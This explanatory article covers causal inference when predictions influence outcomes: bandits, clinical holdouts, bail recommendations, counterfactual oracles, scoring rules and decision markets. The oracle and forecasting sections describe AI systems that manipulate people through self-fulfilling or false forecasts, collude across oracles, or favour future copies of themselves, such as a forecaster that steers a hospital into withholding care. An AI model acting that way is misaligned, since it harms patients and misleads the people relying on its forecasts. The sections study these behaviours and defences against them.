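Small propensities limit a related test, which checks whether a model's predicted ranges contain the outcome as often as intended. In September 2026, Qiao and colleagues proved that if every action's propensity stays above a floor, p_min, the coverage error for the worst-predicted action shrinks roughly as 1/√(T × p_min), where T is the number of decisions. They also proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate without often giving uninformative ranges.

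T × p_min is in effect the sample size. If the clinic randomizes 5% of 149,000 decisions with a fair coin, each treatment has at least a 2.5% chance of being chosen in any decision, so T × p_min is 3,725, about the number per group in the earlier calculation. If that minimum were 0.25%, the same precision would take ten times as many decisions.

In a simulation with 20 actions and a floor of 0.5%, a standard method missed its 90% target by 42 points for the worst-predicted action. Weighting reduced the miss to 7 points. In another simulation, the researchers supplied badly wrong propensities. The weighted method then missed by 25 points, no better than the standard one, while the doubly robust version missed by 3. They suggest a floor of 1% as a practical reference only for the setting they tested.

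### Randomness that AI systems already have

Many AI systems, including chatbots, already choose their outputs partly at random. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (July 2026), Athey, Imbens and Ji proposed treating each such choice as an experiment on one person.

Suppose a company wants to know whether friendly replies keep users talking. For each question, the chatbot generates two replies and shows one of them at random. The company logs whether each reply was friendly and how likely each was to be shown. It then compares two groups:

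- users who saw a friendly reply when the other one was plain
- users who saw a plain reply when the other one was friendly

In both groups, the chatbot had generated one reply of each kind, and chance decided which one the user saw. The user's mood or question may have influenced which replies the chatbot generated, but not which of the two was shown, so the comparison is valid even if nobody recorded the user's mood. If the odds were unequal, the company weights the cases to correct for this. It drops pairs in which both replies were friendly or both were plain, since they contain no contrast. The company can use the same two groups to test a model that predicts how users will respond to each kind of reply.

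This adds no randomness for users, because the system was going to choose at random anyway, but it works only if the choice within each pair is random, with known probabilities. If the company didn't log the probabilities, it can estimate them by running the chatbot again on the same question, but only with the same model version, instructions and settings. An alternative that the system picked by a fixed rule, such as always logging the second-ranked item, does not qualify.

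Athey and colleagues offer a way to check the reruns. Among questions where 30% of reruns are friendly, about 30% of the replies users saw should have been friendly. Recommendation systems are harder to rerun than language models, because companies may update them often, while language model providers keep many old versions available.

If the chatbot's friendly replies also tend to be longer, the comparison measures the effect of friendly replies as this chatbot writes them, including their length. Athey and colleagues also recommend dropping cases in which one kind of reply was nearly certain, because their weights would be very large. The result then describes only users who could realistically have received either kind of reply, so it can't be used to test a prediction about a reply the chatbot would almost never give.

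### When earlier results change the odds

Bandit methods change the odds of choosing each action as results come in, and this biases plain averages. Suppose an action works half the time, and a clinic tries it once, then again only if the first try worked. Half the time, the first try fails and the clinic records an average of 0%. The other half, it succeeds, and the two tries average 75% in expectation. The expected average is therefore 37.5% instead of 50%, because the clinic stops after a first failure and has no later tries to offset it.

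Weighting can remove the bias if the clinic keeps some chance of trying again after a failure. Suppose that chance is 10%. A success on that second try then counts ten times, and dividing the weighted total by the two opportunities gives 50% on average. The plain average would still be about 39%. Weighting can't correct the bias in confidence-bound methods, because they choose without randomness and the propensity is always 0 or 1.

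Removing the bias doesn't make the usual margins of error valid. As the odds of an action fall, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate. The estimate may then no longer follow the bell curve that those margins assume. Athey and colleagues describe one line of work that adjusts the weights again as the odds shift, to restore the bell curve.

Another approach changes the experiment itself. Liang and Bojinov (2023), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, mix a bandit method with a coin toss. If the bandit would give the drug with probability q, the patient gets it with probability

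δ/2 + (1 − δ)q

where δ is the share of decisions left to the coin. This share can shrink over time, but has to do so more slowly than 1/t^(1/4). A share that followed that limit exactly would still be 5% at the 149,000th decision.

The design also solves a problem with checking results early. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data, so a clinic that checks after every patient and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Liang and Bojinov use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true effect, so the clinic can check as often as it likes. By their formula, these intervals are at least 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many cases. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In their simulations, the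 intervals were usually narrow enough to be informative after about 1,000 cases. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) narrows them by adjusting for recorded information about each case.

Adapting the odds helps only if results arrive while there are still decisions to make. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* gives the example of a campaign to raise election turnout, where every outcome arrives on the same day. A drug whose benefit takes a year to appear poses a similar problem.

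### Limiting the harm

An organization can limit the harm from a holdout in several ways, but most of them change which cases the result applies to. Weighting can't correct for this when some cases had no chance of being randomized.

**Randomizing only close calls** sacrifices little, because the options score about the same under the decision policy. Athey and colleagues cite an experiment at the search engine Bing that randomized positions only among the top-ranked advertisements. Results from such a test apply only to close calls, so a model could pass and still be badly wrong about cases where the policy clearly favors one option.

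Excluding risky cases has a similar effect. If the clinic's doctors refuse to randomize severe patients, the test prevents 4 relapses per 100 randomized patients instead of causing 2. But it then measures the 10-point benefit in mild patients, while the average benefit over all patients is 15 points.

**Allowing only approved actions** prevents the test from measuring the effects of any others. If a doctor approves the options separately for each patient, the result applies only to patients for whom the doctor found both options acceptable. That judgment may depend on things nobody recorded, which would make it hard to say who those patients are. The clinic should at least count the patients it excluded and record why.

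**Uneven odds** reduce harm without changing which patients are studied. The clinic could assign "no drug" to 10% of the randomized patients instead of half. Detecting the 28-point error would then take about 260 randomized patients instead of 86, but only 26 would go without the drug instead of 43.

A **conservative bandit** is a method that experiments only when total results are very likely to stay above a set fraction of what current practice would achieve. Under current practice, 69.5% of the clinic's patients stay well. If the clinic will accept at most 1% fewer, it can randomize only one patient in 100 at first, because every randomized patient might relapse. Once results show that randomizing causes only 2 extra relapses per 100 randomized patients, it could randomize about a third. Most of the randomized patients then come from late in the period, so if patients change over time,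 the clinic has to weight each one according to the share it was randomizing when that patient arrived.

**Stopping rules** end the test once the measured harm passes a limit. The result then describes only the patients who arrived before the test stopped. Liang and Bojinov, whose intervals likewise cover only the people in the experiment so far, cite case studies at LinkedIn and Microsoft in which those people often differed from the wider user base. The final estimate will also usually exaggerate the harm, because the test is more likely to stop when chance has made the harm look larger than it is.

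## Withholding the prediction from some cases

QRISK3 is a model that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which reduce the risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains how this affects later versions of the model. Treatment prevents some heart attacks and strokes in patients with high scores, so a model refitted to their records underestimates the risk of similar patients in future. This is an example of performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and so change the outcome it predicted.

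One solution is to withhold the prediction from the decision-maker in a random share of cases. The decision-maker still chooses the action, whereas the tests described so far usually assigned it at random. Withholding the prediction is easier to arrange where nobody would accept random treatment or bail decisions, but it measures different things.

### What withholding a prediction measures

Suppose a group of patients have identical records and the same underlying risk. Over ten years, 30% would have a heart attack or stroke without statins, and 20% would with statins. Doctors prescribe statins to 20% of the group when they see no score and to 80% when they see a high score. The rate of heart attack or stroke is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28% without the score and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22% with it.

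| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome without the prediction | Rate when doctors see no score | 28% |
| Effect of showing the prediction | 22% − 28% | −6 points |
| Effect of the action (statins) | 20% − 30% | −10 points |

If chance decides which patients' doctors see the score, comparing the two groups gives the 28% and the 6-point reduction, but not the effect of statins. The results would be the same if the rate were 31% without statins and 16% with them, and the score raised prescribing from 20% to only 60%. Statins would then reduce the risk by 15 points instead of 10.

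With prescription records, an analyst could divide the 6 points by the rise in prescribing, as with the computer's recommendations in the drug example. This works only if the score has no effect on patients except by changing who gets statins.

The 28% is the risk when the score is withheld, or P(Y|do(no score),X) in the earlier notation, because withholding the score is the action assigned at random. It is not the risk for untreated patients, since a fifth of the patients without a score get statins anyway.

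### Updating a risk score

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes fitting each new version of a score only to a random set of patients whose doctors saw no score. These doctors follow existing guidelines and their own judgment. In the example, the new version would correctly predict 28%, so a doctor would know how much risk remains under usual care.

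Refitting the model to patients whose doctors saw the score, which the paper calls naive updating, can make the score swing back and forth. Suppose doctors treat any score above 25% as high, and otherwise prescribe as they would without a score. The first version predicts 28%, so doctors prescribe more statins and only 22% of patients fall ill. The second version therefore predicts 22%, doctors return to their usual prescribing, and 28% fall ill. The third version predicts 28% again. Every version is wrong about what happens while it is in use, and under every second version, patients go without statins that their doctors would have prescribed if the score had been correct.

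Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove more generally that naive updating can't keep harm low for two periods in a row. An inaccurate score causes harm immediately, and an accurate one leads to effective treatment, which makes the next set of records misleading.

If doctors respond more gradually, the score may settle, but not necessarily at a useful value. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A score of 30% could lead doctors to treat the patient just enough to make the risk 30%. The score would then be accurate, but a doctor who knew the untreated risk was 50% would choose stronger treatment.

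Keeping the old version avoids this problem, but its errors grow as patients and medical care change. In a simulation with changing risks, results worsened over time with the old score and worsened dramatically with naive updating. With a holdout, results stayed good except for a sharp, temporary decline each time some patients went without scores.

Existing records are a poor substitute for a holdout. Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't serve as the comparison group, because usual care without a score includes treating some patients. Patients whose doctors chose not to use the score might serve, but only if those patients and doctors are typical. Adjusting for recorded treatments has the problems of hidden confounding and poor overlap described earlier.

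### How many patients to hold out

Let N be the total number of patients involved in one update, and n the number held out to train the new version. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients. Costs can include both illness and treatment. Each additional held-out patient loses the benefit of a score but makes the score slightly better for everyone else. At the best size, the loss to one more patient equals the total gain to the others.

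Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a single best size under these conditions:

- The cost for patients without a score does not depend on how many there are.
- More training data always improves the score, but with diminishing returns.
- A score trained on very few patients is worse than none, and one trained on enough patients is better than none.

If the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of held-out patients, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population size. A population four times as large then needs only twice as many held-out patients.

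The first condition could fail if doctors learn from the scores which patients are at risk and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. Withholding scores from entire hospitals would help, but Chislett and colleagues warn that the hospitals chosen may not be typical. Volunteers would probably not be typical either. Withholding a useful score is also ethically contentious, though both papers argue that inaccurate scores could harm far more patients.

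Over many updates, developers can also choose how often to update. Suppose N patients arrive each year, and developers update the score every δ years, holding out n patients each time. Leaving out constants, the yearly cost compared with a perfect score is roughly

n/δ + N/n + Nδ

The first term is the loss to held-out patients. The second is the loss from limited training data, and the third is the loss from changes in risk since the last update. If n grows as N^(1/3) and δ shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), each term grows as N^(2/3). With 1,000 times as many patients, developers would hold out ten times as many per update and update ten times as often. The total loss would rise 100-fold, so the loss per patient would fall by 90%.

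This result depends on updating more often as the population grows. If the interval between updates is fixed, the third term grows in proportion to N. The losses from keeping the old score and from naive updating also grow at least in proportion to N. The holdout still has an advantage because more frequent updates reduce its loss per patient, while naive updates, however frequent, are fitted to outcomes that the score has already influenced.

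The proof also assumes that risks change gradually, that the squared error falls as 1/n, and that the harm from a wrong score is proportional to its squared error. The last assumption is a simplification, because if doctors use a cutoff of 25%, an error matters only when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the cutoff. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that versions of their results hold under a looser relationship between error and harm.

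Outcomes must also arrive soon enough to use. However often developers update a model of ten-year risk, they can't learn much from last year's patients.

The paper also claims that essentially no method without a holdout can keep losses this low. Its proof covers any method whose error does not shrink to zero as the population grows. It argues separately that all the alternatives have such an error, because it is hard to tell which treatments a score caused. This argument is plausible for complex medical decisions, but weaker where software makes the decisions and logs everything it used.

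Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout size for updating ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors can use the score to decide who should take it. They assumed a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is about 400,000. The best holdout size was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years was 8,172.

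The paper gives the rate without a score as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another. If nobody had a score, there would be about 9,400 or 8,800 cases at these rates, so using the updated score would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 of them. The held-out women would have 17 to 32 more cases than if they had received scores.

The exact size of the holdout makes little difference here. A more flexible method gave a best size of 13,313, with 8,164 expected cases. Erring on the large side is safer, because the score can get much worse when trained on too little data. These figures are only illustrative, since the researchers lacked the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients.

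### An AI scored only on unread answers

AI safety researchers have proposed a similar method to stop an AI from using its predictions to influence people. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it may give self-fulfilling answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, whose answers a random process occasionally erases before anyone reads them. An automated system keeps a hidden copy of each erased answer and scores it against the outcome. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read.

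If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, the reward could be

−(F − o)² if the answer is erased, and 0 otherwise

The best answer is then the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. An unread answer can't influence F, so the oracle gains nothing by trying to manipulate people or by shading its answer to steer them toward a particular action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. As intended, the network's error fell to zero in the cases where its prediction was erased, but not in the others. A network trained on the cases people read would instead move toward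 predicting 10.5 for this company, which would be accurate only because people believed it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

Random erasure therefore trains an AI to predict what would happen if no one saw its prediction, as a clinical holdout does. This is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm.

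Erasing a prediction does not by itself reveal the effect of an action. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Even then, if doctors choose which patients get the treatment, learning its effect would require a second random draw to decide who receives it.

The erasures also have to be unpredictable. The online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* quotes an argument for this by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If an AI can't tell the cases developers will use for training from the rest, an AI that behaves well in training should also behave well in use. The argument is about how the AI answers, not what happens after people read the answer. If many people act on it, the outcome may be very different from the prediction.

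After an answer is erased, people will be tempted to ask the question again. If they read the second answer, it may influence the outcome used to score the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out repeating a question. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes note that people might rephrase the question instead, and that answers to related questions might reveal the erased answer.

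They also describe two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer but people read the other's. If the two answers are similar, erasing one changes little, and together the oracles may settle on a self-fulfilling prediction.

Training this way is slow. If 1% of answers are erased, it takes about 100 questions to produce one training example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the answers depend on that model accurately predicting what would happen if nobody read them.

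Both versions could fail if the AI cares about more than its reward for the current question. For example, if people will read its answer, it might choose one that helps future copies of itself earn more reward. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may produce an AI that considers only the current question, but they do not know how to make this more likely.

### Showing a judge an algorithm's recommendation

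Randomly withholding a recommendation can also show whether it improves people's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail from people who have been arrested or release them without it. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a randomly chosen half of cases.

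A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second error can't be observed directly, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released without bail. But the experiment can still show whether the recommendation makes that error more or less common.

Suppose 75 of every 100 people would commit no crime if released. Apart from chance, this number is the same in both halves of the experiment. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the recommendation and 63 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 15 cases to 12. The researchers don't know that the total is 75, but the reduction is 3 whatever the total. This works as long as the recommendation affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision.

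In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate, overall or within the race and sex groups the researchers compared. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

The experiment never let the algorithm decide alone, so the data give only a range for how well it would have done. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3, an outdated language model, also did worse than the judge on this measure. The judge was clearly preferable to the algorithm if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive.

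These results measure the effect of showing the recommendation, not the effect of cash bail, because the judge still decided who had to pay it. The definition of an error also does not account for the effect of bail. Requiring bail counts as correct if the person would have committed a crime without it, even if they would also have committed one with it. Finding out whether bail prevents crime would take a different experiment or further assumptions.

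### When people respond to the experiment itself

Showing a recommendation in half of all cases may have a different effect from showing it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that the Dane County study involved a single judge, who saw the recommendation in even-numbered cases but not odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore advice that is missing half the time, but come to rely on it if it were always there. Judges might also pay less attention to an algorithm if it calls too many people high-risk or if they have seen it make mistakes.

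This could distort a trial. Suppose always following the algorithm would increase the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points. When judges disagree with its advice, they follow it 10% of the time, plus 0.4 percentage points for each 1% of their cases in which they see it. If two judges each see the advice in half their cases, they follow it 30% of the time when they disagree, and the trial measures an increase of 6 points. If one judge sees it in every case and the other never does, the first follows it 50% of the time, and the trial measures an increase of 10 points. The county could expect the larger increase if it gave every judge the recommendation in every case.

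The experiment can also overstate the recommendation's effect. If judges pay less attention after seeing many high-risk warnings, the recommendation will influence them more when they see it in only half their cases than it would in full use.

Raji and Liu applied their models of judges' behavior to the Dane County data. Changing how they distributed the recommendations among simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but had little effect for white men. These simulations show how much the modeled behavior could matter, not how the real judge behaved. An earlier analysis of the study found no significant sign that cases affected one another. However, its test shuffled which cases came with a recommendation and kept the share of cases with one the same, so it couldn't detect a response to that share.

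A better design would randomize how often each judge sees the recommendation, as well as the cases in which they see it. This would require many judges, because a difference between two judges could be due to their own habits. Clinical holdouts have a similar problem, because doctors who see scores for 97% of their patients may treat the other 3% differently from how doctors who have never used the score would.

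The effect of a prediction also depends on what people think it means. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà, 2026) describes an oncologist whose patient has two months to live, according to a model. Intensive treatment might help if the model learned from patients who had little treatment, but palliative care may be better if those patients had the most intensive treatment. In the paper's simulations, a single mistaken belief could make outcomes worse than with no prediction, even when the user reasoned perfectly from that belief.

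A score fitted to a holdout predicts the risk under usual care. A doctor who stopped treatment because of a low score would therefore make the same mistake as one who sent pneumonia patients with asthma home.

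## Rewarding forecasters whose answers are acted on

When people act on forecasts, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can raise its score by forecasting better or by steering people toward actions whose outcomes are easy to forecast. This incentive to steer affects human experts, traders in betting markets and AI systems trained on a score. The counterfactual oracle avoids it by earning its reward only on answers that nobody reads, but someone choosing between actions has to read the forecasts.

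### How a false forecast can raise a score

Suppose a company can launch one of two products and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. Its forecaster believes the first has a 50% chance and the second a 25% chance. The company penalizes the forecaster by the Brier score, so a lower score is better.

If the forecaster is honest, the company launches the first product and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says that the first product has only a 20% chance, the company launches the second, and the expected penalty is

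0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The forecaster gets a better score by lying, and the company's chance of success falls by half. The lie doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, because the company never launches the first product and so never checks the 20% forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives this example with the logarithmic score instead, and credits it to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the same cause. Forecasts for actions that weren't taken can't be checked against what happened, so the forecaster gains more from some choices than from others.

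Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of events that the forecast can't influence. They also give better expected scores for events that are easier to predict. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

Hudson describes a hospital where this could kill people. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20%. A forecaster that optimizes only its score will report a 90% chance of death without the extra care and a higher chance with it, so the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it forecasts honestly and the hospital gives the care.

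Training on past records does not directly reward an AI for steering, because its forecasts had no influence on what happened in those records. Hudson lists ways it could still end up steering. The AI might search for the forecast with the highest expected score. Competition between models might favor those that steer. Or a model trained only on past records might behave differently once its forecasts affect outcomes.

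### Weighting scores by the chance of each action

Chen and colleagues found a solution, which they develop further in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). The company chooses partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being chosen, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. The forecaster then gets the best expected score only by giving honest forecasts for every action.

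Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give a short derivation. Let φₐ be the probability that the company takes action a after it has seen the forecasts. Let S(rₐ) be the score that the forecaster expects from reporting rₐ for that action, if the company takes it. The forecaster's total expected score is

Σₐ φₐ × S(rₐ)/φₐ = Σₐ S(rₐ)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. This leaves a sum of separate scores, one for each action, and a strictly proper score is highest in expectation only when the forecaster reports its true belief. If φₐ were zero for some action, that action's term would disappear from the sum, and the forecaster could lie about it without lowering its score. The forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities, but it has to trust that none of them is zero.

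This is inverse propensity weighting applied to scores. Randomizing without the weights is not enough, as the product example shows if the company launches the product with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time:

| How the company chooses and scores | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecasts | 0.250 | 0.188 |
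| Follows them 95% of the time, no weights | 0.247 | 0.195 |
| Follows them 95% of the time, with weights | 0.438 | 0.528 |

In the first two rows, the forecaster gains by lying. In the third, the forecaster loses 0.09 by lying, which is the square of the 30-point error in the forecast for the first product.

To keep the forecaster honest, the company launches the weaker product 5% of the time, which lowers its average chance of success by 1.25 percentage points. Launching the weaker product less often reduces this loss but makes the scores noisier. At 5%, a forecast about the weaker product counts 20 times when the company checks it, and the honest forecaster's penalty has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The noise in the average penalty takes about 190 decisions to fall to 0.09, which is how much honesty lowers the forecaster's average penalty. If the company launches the weaker product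 only 0.1% of the time, this takes about 10,000 decisions.

Wang and Pfeiffer adapt the method to betting. If an action has a 5% chance of being chosen, a contract on it pays $20 instead of $1 when the company takes the action and it succeeds. A trader who thinks the action would succeed 40% of the time should pay up to 40 cents for the contract, since 5% × 40% × $20 = $0.40. The trader pays in advance, so can't owe more later, but loses the money whenever the company does something else.

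Hudson raises some practical objections. People often can't commit to taking a very bad action, even rarely, and they may not know the exact probability that they would choose each action. For an AI, if the probabilities are very small, the developer needs a very large amount of training data.

The theorem also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will move it to a private banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may therefore exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can remove this incentive by reducing the forecaster's pay whenever the hall is chosen, by exactly what the forecaster gains from that choice. If the mayor knows that amount only roughly, she can't guarantee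 honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will stray from the truth and how much worse off this will leave the mayor.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution needs no random decisions. The company asks at least two forecasters and rewards each one by how much its score beats the average score of the others. If steering the company toward a predictable product improves one forecaster's score, it improves the others' by the same amount, so steering doesn't increase anyone's reward.

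In one version, the company uses only the most favorable forecast for each product. Suppose both forecasters know that the true chances are 50% for the first product and 25% for the second. If one reports 20% for the first product and the other is honest, the company still launches the first, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09. If both report 20%, the company launches the second and they tie, but either could win by 0.09 by telling the truth. A forecaster who exaggerates by reporting 60% for the second product gets it launched but loses by 0.12.

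Hudson proves that the company takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honesty in this way. The forecasts for actions the company rejects may still be wrong, because nobody checks them. The company can get honest forecasts for some of those actions by adding a little randomness to its choice among the actions it would be willing to take, without ever risking a disastrous one.

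Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. To simulate an AI that steers, the training rewarded each network for the effect of its forecasts on the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the actions taken but much worse at predicting the rest, and the results for the simulated decision-maker stopped improving early. Accuracy and results both kept improving when the networks competed, and competition also removed steering that a network had already learned. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, although in one experiment the two competing forecasts differed.

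Competition removes the incentive to steer decisions, but it doesn't remove confounding. In the drug example, two models competing on the clinic's ordinary cases would both score best by giving the misleading relapse rates of 37% with the drug and 24% without it. Hudson's setup avoids this because the choice depends only on the forecasts. Random assignment with known probabilities solves both problems, so it is harder to replace than it would be if incentives were the only problem.

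### Betting on what a decision would lead to

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each possible action, whose prices help decide which action to take. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a company's new product succeeds. If the company doesn't launch the product, the market cancels the bets and refunds the traders. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later used the name "futarchy" for a form of government in which voters choose the goals and market prices determine the policies.

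The conditional probabilities from decision markets are observational, so they can mislead in the same way as the forecasts about a pause in AI training. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a blog post, made this point in 2015. But supporters often treat the prices as the answer to the decision-maker's question. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) argues that decision markets would give cleaner conditional probabilities, "which is exactly what a decision maker needs".

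Hanson accepts that prices conditional on a decision may not match the decision's effects. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes a board that knows more than traders about how keeping or dismissing the chief executive would affect the company. The prices can then favor keeping the executive even though the traders' own best estimate favors dismissal. He argues that this bias arises only if the decision uses information that the prices lack, and that large errors of this kind are rare.

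He therefore suggests letting the market make the decision itself, or letting the people who decide trade in it and so reveal what they know. He also says the organizer should announce when the decision will happen, use prices from a short period just before it, and pay traders more for information as that period approaches. The dispute is mainly about whether these precautions are enough.

### The two coins

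The blogger Dynomight argues that letting the market decide does not make its prices causal. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Traders buy contracts on both coins. The organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds the contracts on the other coin.

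Given what the traders know at the start, coin A is the better choice. But suppose they expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to $1, the organizer will flip it, and everyone who bought it for less will profit. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizer won't flip it, and the buyers will get their money back. Traders therefore can't lose by buying coin B at any price below $1, so its price should rise far above 59 cents.

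In 2025, Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. Coin B's nature was to be revealed a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the site's newsletter, coin B rose to about 90%. A user opened more markets on the two coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

Dynomight takes this as proof that traders will knowingly price the worse option higher. The newsletter accepts the result but calls the market an artificial case, comparable to gerrymandering in an election. It lists three special features: the traders knew the exact odds, the truth about one option came out before the market closed, and the market's price determined which coin to flip.

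Only the second of these is essential. Traders would pay extra for coin B even if they knew its odds only roughly and a committee made the choice, as long as the committee learned the truth before choosing. Real decision-makers also often learn something important before they choose. For example, a hospital may be waiting for a scan before deciding on a risky operation, so a bet on the operation will probably count only if the scan is favorable.

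In the original example, the high early price does no harm if the organizer waits, because the traders learn the truth before the market closes and the final prices lead to the right choice. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version, in which the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. If it is 1, the market closes at once, and if it is 2, the organizer reveals the truth about coin B. The market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out.

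If coin B has the higher price at the start, the organizer will flip it in every case except when the truth comes out first and is bad. The chance of that is 0.5 × 41% = 20.5%, so a contract on coin B is worth

0.59 / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 74 cents

Coin A is worth 60 cents, so if the market closes early, the organizer flips the wrong coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the error can be much larger. By the same calculation, coin B would still trade above coin A if coin B had only a 43% chance of landing heads.

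Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of coin B is badly biased in both versions. He attributes this to new information arriving after traders set the price but before someone decides. For the harder version, he proposes holding a market just before every moment when the decision could happen, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options, so that nothing new can come out between the price and the choice. This works if the organizer can identify those moments and the prices reflect everything that will influence the decision. Both conditions are realistic for a scheduled board vote, but less so for a government that may act at any time.

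Manifold users later ran a market that chose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against one opponent, and the market won 4–3. The newsletter's doubts about whether this is a meaningful test are justified, since random moves would win such a match half the time.

### What no payout rule can reveal

Dynomight also has a theorem that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. Suppose that if a market's final price is below 50 cents, the market cancels all bets and the organizer does not act. Two traders agree that there is a 50% chance the final price will be at least 50 cents, and that the action would succeed 60% of the time in that case. If the organizer acted after a lower price, one trader thinks the action would succeed 10% of the time and the other thinks 40%.

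Their estimates of the action's overall chance of success are therefore 35% and 50%. But any payout can depend only on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome, and the organizer sees an outcome only after a high price. Both traders expect the same payments under every rule, so they will place the same bets, and no one can tell from the price which estimate a trader holds.

Overlap fails here because the organizer never acts after a low price. The theorem does not apply if the organizer sometimes acts despite a low price, so it is consistent with the result of Chen and colleagues, which requires every action to have some chance of being taken.

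Defenders of decision markets reply that an organizer needs to know only which action is best, not the exact value of the others. A trader can overpay for an unlikely option because the market will probably refund the bet. But if the trader's own bid would make that option win, there is no refund, and the trader can expect to lose money by overpaying. This is a good reason to trust the market's choice of winner more than the losing options' prices, as long as no important information arrives after the bid. The harder coin example shows how late information can make the ranking wrong.

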